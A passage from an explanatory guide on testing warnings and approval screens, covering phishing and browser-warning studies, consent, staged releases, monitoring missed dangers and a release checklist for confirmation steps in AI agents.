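Showing that a new screen does not harm legitimate work can take even more people. Before the experiment starts, the team has to choose the largest drop in the approval rate it would accept. If the limit is 5 percentage points and both screens have a true approval rate of 87.5%, ruling out a larger drop takes about 170 people per group, with six harmless requests each. Yan did not set such a limit in advance and therefore does not claim that people completed the required actions equally well with all three designs.

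### Four ways to study people's responses

| Method | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request | Whether people catch a known danger | People may recognise the fake |
| Telemetry, the automatic recording of product use | What large numbers of people do in ordinary use | It rarely shows whether a warning was right or why people ignored it |
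| Asking people at the moment of decision | Reasons and misunderstandings | People who answer may differ from those who don't, and may not know their own reasons |
| Repeated exposure over weeks | Habituation | It is slow, and people drop out |

A planted request gives the team a case with a known right answer. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment in which a company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees during their normal work over 15 months. Warnings above the emails helped, but listing the reasons for suspicion did not make them significantly more effective. Falling for a simulated email and then seeing an optional training page made employees more susceptible to later phishing emails. The researchers suggest that this combination may have given employees a false sense of security. A team that explains its planted requests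 afterwards should therefore check what people learn from the explanation.

People can easily recognise fake threats that repeat or arrive on a regular schedule. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing test that never sent anyone the same template twice, randomised the timing within each month, and targeted each person at most ten times. A test of an agent's approval screen could likewise vary the command and when it appears in the session.

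In the main part of their study of the airport system, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 images containing fake weapons. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% of such images looked unrealistic in position or scenario. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Officers at that airport detected 88% of the fakes, but this overstates their ability to find real weapons if they sometimes spotted a fake because it was badly placed. The fakes are also meant to make threats appear more often, because people miss more threats when threats are very rare. A good detection rate may last only as long as the planting continues.

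Telemetry records behaviour in real situations, but the people who share their data are not always typical. Only about 1% of Firefox users shared the data that Akhawe and Felt analysed, and the researchers suspected that people who agree to share data may be more willing to click through warnings. Telemetry can still give clues about whether people pay attention to warnings. Chrome users continued past 81.8% of certificate warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, which suggests that at least some of them took in the message.

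Asking users a short question, as Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and their colleagues did with browser users, can help explain such differences. Akhawe and Felt recommend also asking about other features, because people who realise the study is about warnings may start paying more attention to warnings.

Testing the effect of repeated exposure takes longest, but a single session may be enough to discard weak designs. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over five days, and concluded in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017) that one-session tests of habituation are a valid substitute for longer ones. They measured attention, so a team still needs a longer test of what people choose. The three-week phone experiment measured choices, but 32 of the 134 students who started did not continue beyond the first seven days.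 If the people most tired of warnings are the ones who leave, the results will understate the decline in people's response to warnings.

### Consent and being watched

A planted request must be harmless whichever button the person presses, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. People can consent to a study of how they work with an AI agent without knowing which behaviour the researchers will measure, as long as the researchers explain it afterwards. An ethics board should review any deception first. One did so for the phone experiment, in which students believed that the researchers had no connection to the app store. Yan had no access to an ethics board and ran an experiment without a formal review. A company in the same position could pay an independent board to review its study.

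Consent is harder to rely on at work, where people may not feel free to refuse. Airport officers who miss too many fake weapons have to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. That may be reasonable for a safety-critical job, but a team testing a warning should keep individual results from managers. Tests of crisis messages in chatbots need stricter limits. A team should never withhold help from distressed users to create a comparison group, but it can compare two messages that both offer help.

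Being watched can make people more or less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. Laboratory results are therefore better for ranking designs than for predicting how many people will heed a warning in daily use.

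### Staging the release and watching for decay

Felt and colleagues released their experimental Chrome warnings in two stages. In May 2013 they tried the designs on a small scale in developer versions of the browser and were ready to halt any design that made people less safe. In August they gave each copy of the standard version a 1.4% chance of receiving each design, and left 90.2% of copies out of the experiment. Each copy kept the same design throughout.

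The small first stage of a release can reveal serious faults, but early adopters' behavior is a poor predictor of how everyone else will behave. Akhawe and Felt found that people using Chrome's daily test version continued past 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version.

Companies often release a change to one type of customer before another. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans first and left it optional for large organisations, so that administrators had time to review it. Staging the release this way limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the two groups do different work, so comparing them would not show the effect of the change. To measure that effect, a company could give the change to a random share of users within each plan and compare them with the rest.

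After release, an average across all users can hide habituation, because new users keep joining and respond well to their first few warnings. The team should follow the same people over time and compare how they respond to their first, tenth and fiftieth warnings. Click-through rates stayed steady during Felt and colleagues' ten-day experiment, but the researchers acknowledged that ten days might have been too short for the novelty to wear off.

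Misses are harder to monitor than false alarms. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the trigger misses a tenth of those, only about 1 in 10,000 of the actions that draw no warning is a miss. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Investigating restored files and complaints is more productive, as is running a slower, more thorough detector on a sample of the actions that the trigger let through.

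### A release checklist

The criteria below are starting points for a confirmation step for actions that are serious and hard to undo. A team should tighten them if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

| Step | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | The trigger catches at least 90 of 100 unseen dangerous cases and flags at most 25 of 10,000 harmless ones | Improve the trigger |
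| Comprehension | At least seven of eight people can say what they would lose and how to avoid it | Rewrite the message |
| Controlled experiment | Unsafe approvals fall by at least 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, and the interval for legitimate approvals rules out a fall of more than 5 points | Redesign the screen, or test more people if the result is unclear |
| Random 1% of users for two weeks | Confirmed harm does not rise, and the share of sessions with protection turned off rises by less than 1 point | Restore the old screen |
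| Random 10% for a month | The same conditions hold, and people's later responses are close to their first ones | Pause the release and find the cause |

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 26% of the actions flagged by a trigger that just meets the first criterion will be dangerous. With only 100 dangerous cases in the test, a measured catch rate of 90% could reflect a true rate from about 83% to 94%.

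For each signal, the product should log:

- the versions of the trigger and the message, and the detector's score
- whether the message was visible, and for how long
- the person's choice, how quickly they made it, and how many prompts they had already seen in that session
- what the program then did, and whether the person later reversed it or turned protection off.

Commands and conversations can contain secrets, so the log should omit their full text unless the user has agreed to share it, and the team should set a date for deleting the records.

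A team should withdraw a warning immediately if it misdescribes an action or if a button doesn't do what its label says. If a monthly check of 200 warnings finds that fewer than 10% were right, the team should improve the trigger. If the trigger is still accurate but consenting users refuse a quarter fewer planted dangers than in the first month, the team should redesign the message or show fewer prompts. If people still approve more than half of the planted dangers after a redesign, the team should replace the confirmation step with a restriction or a block. For minor, reversible harms, the team can remove the warning for a random group and retire it if that group does just as well without it.
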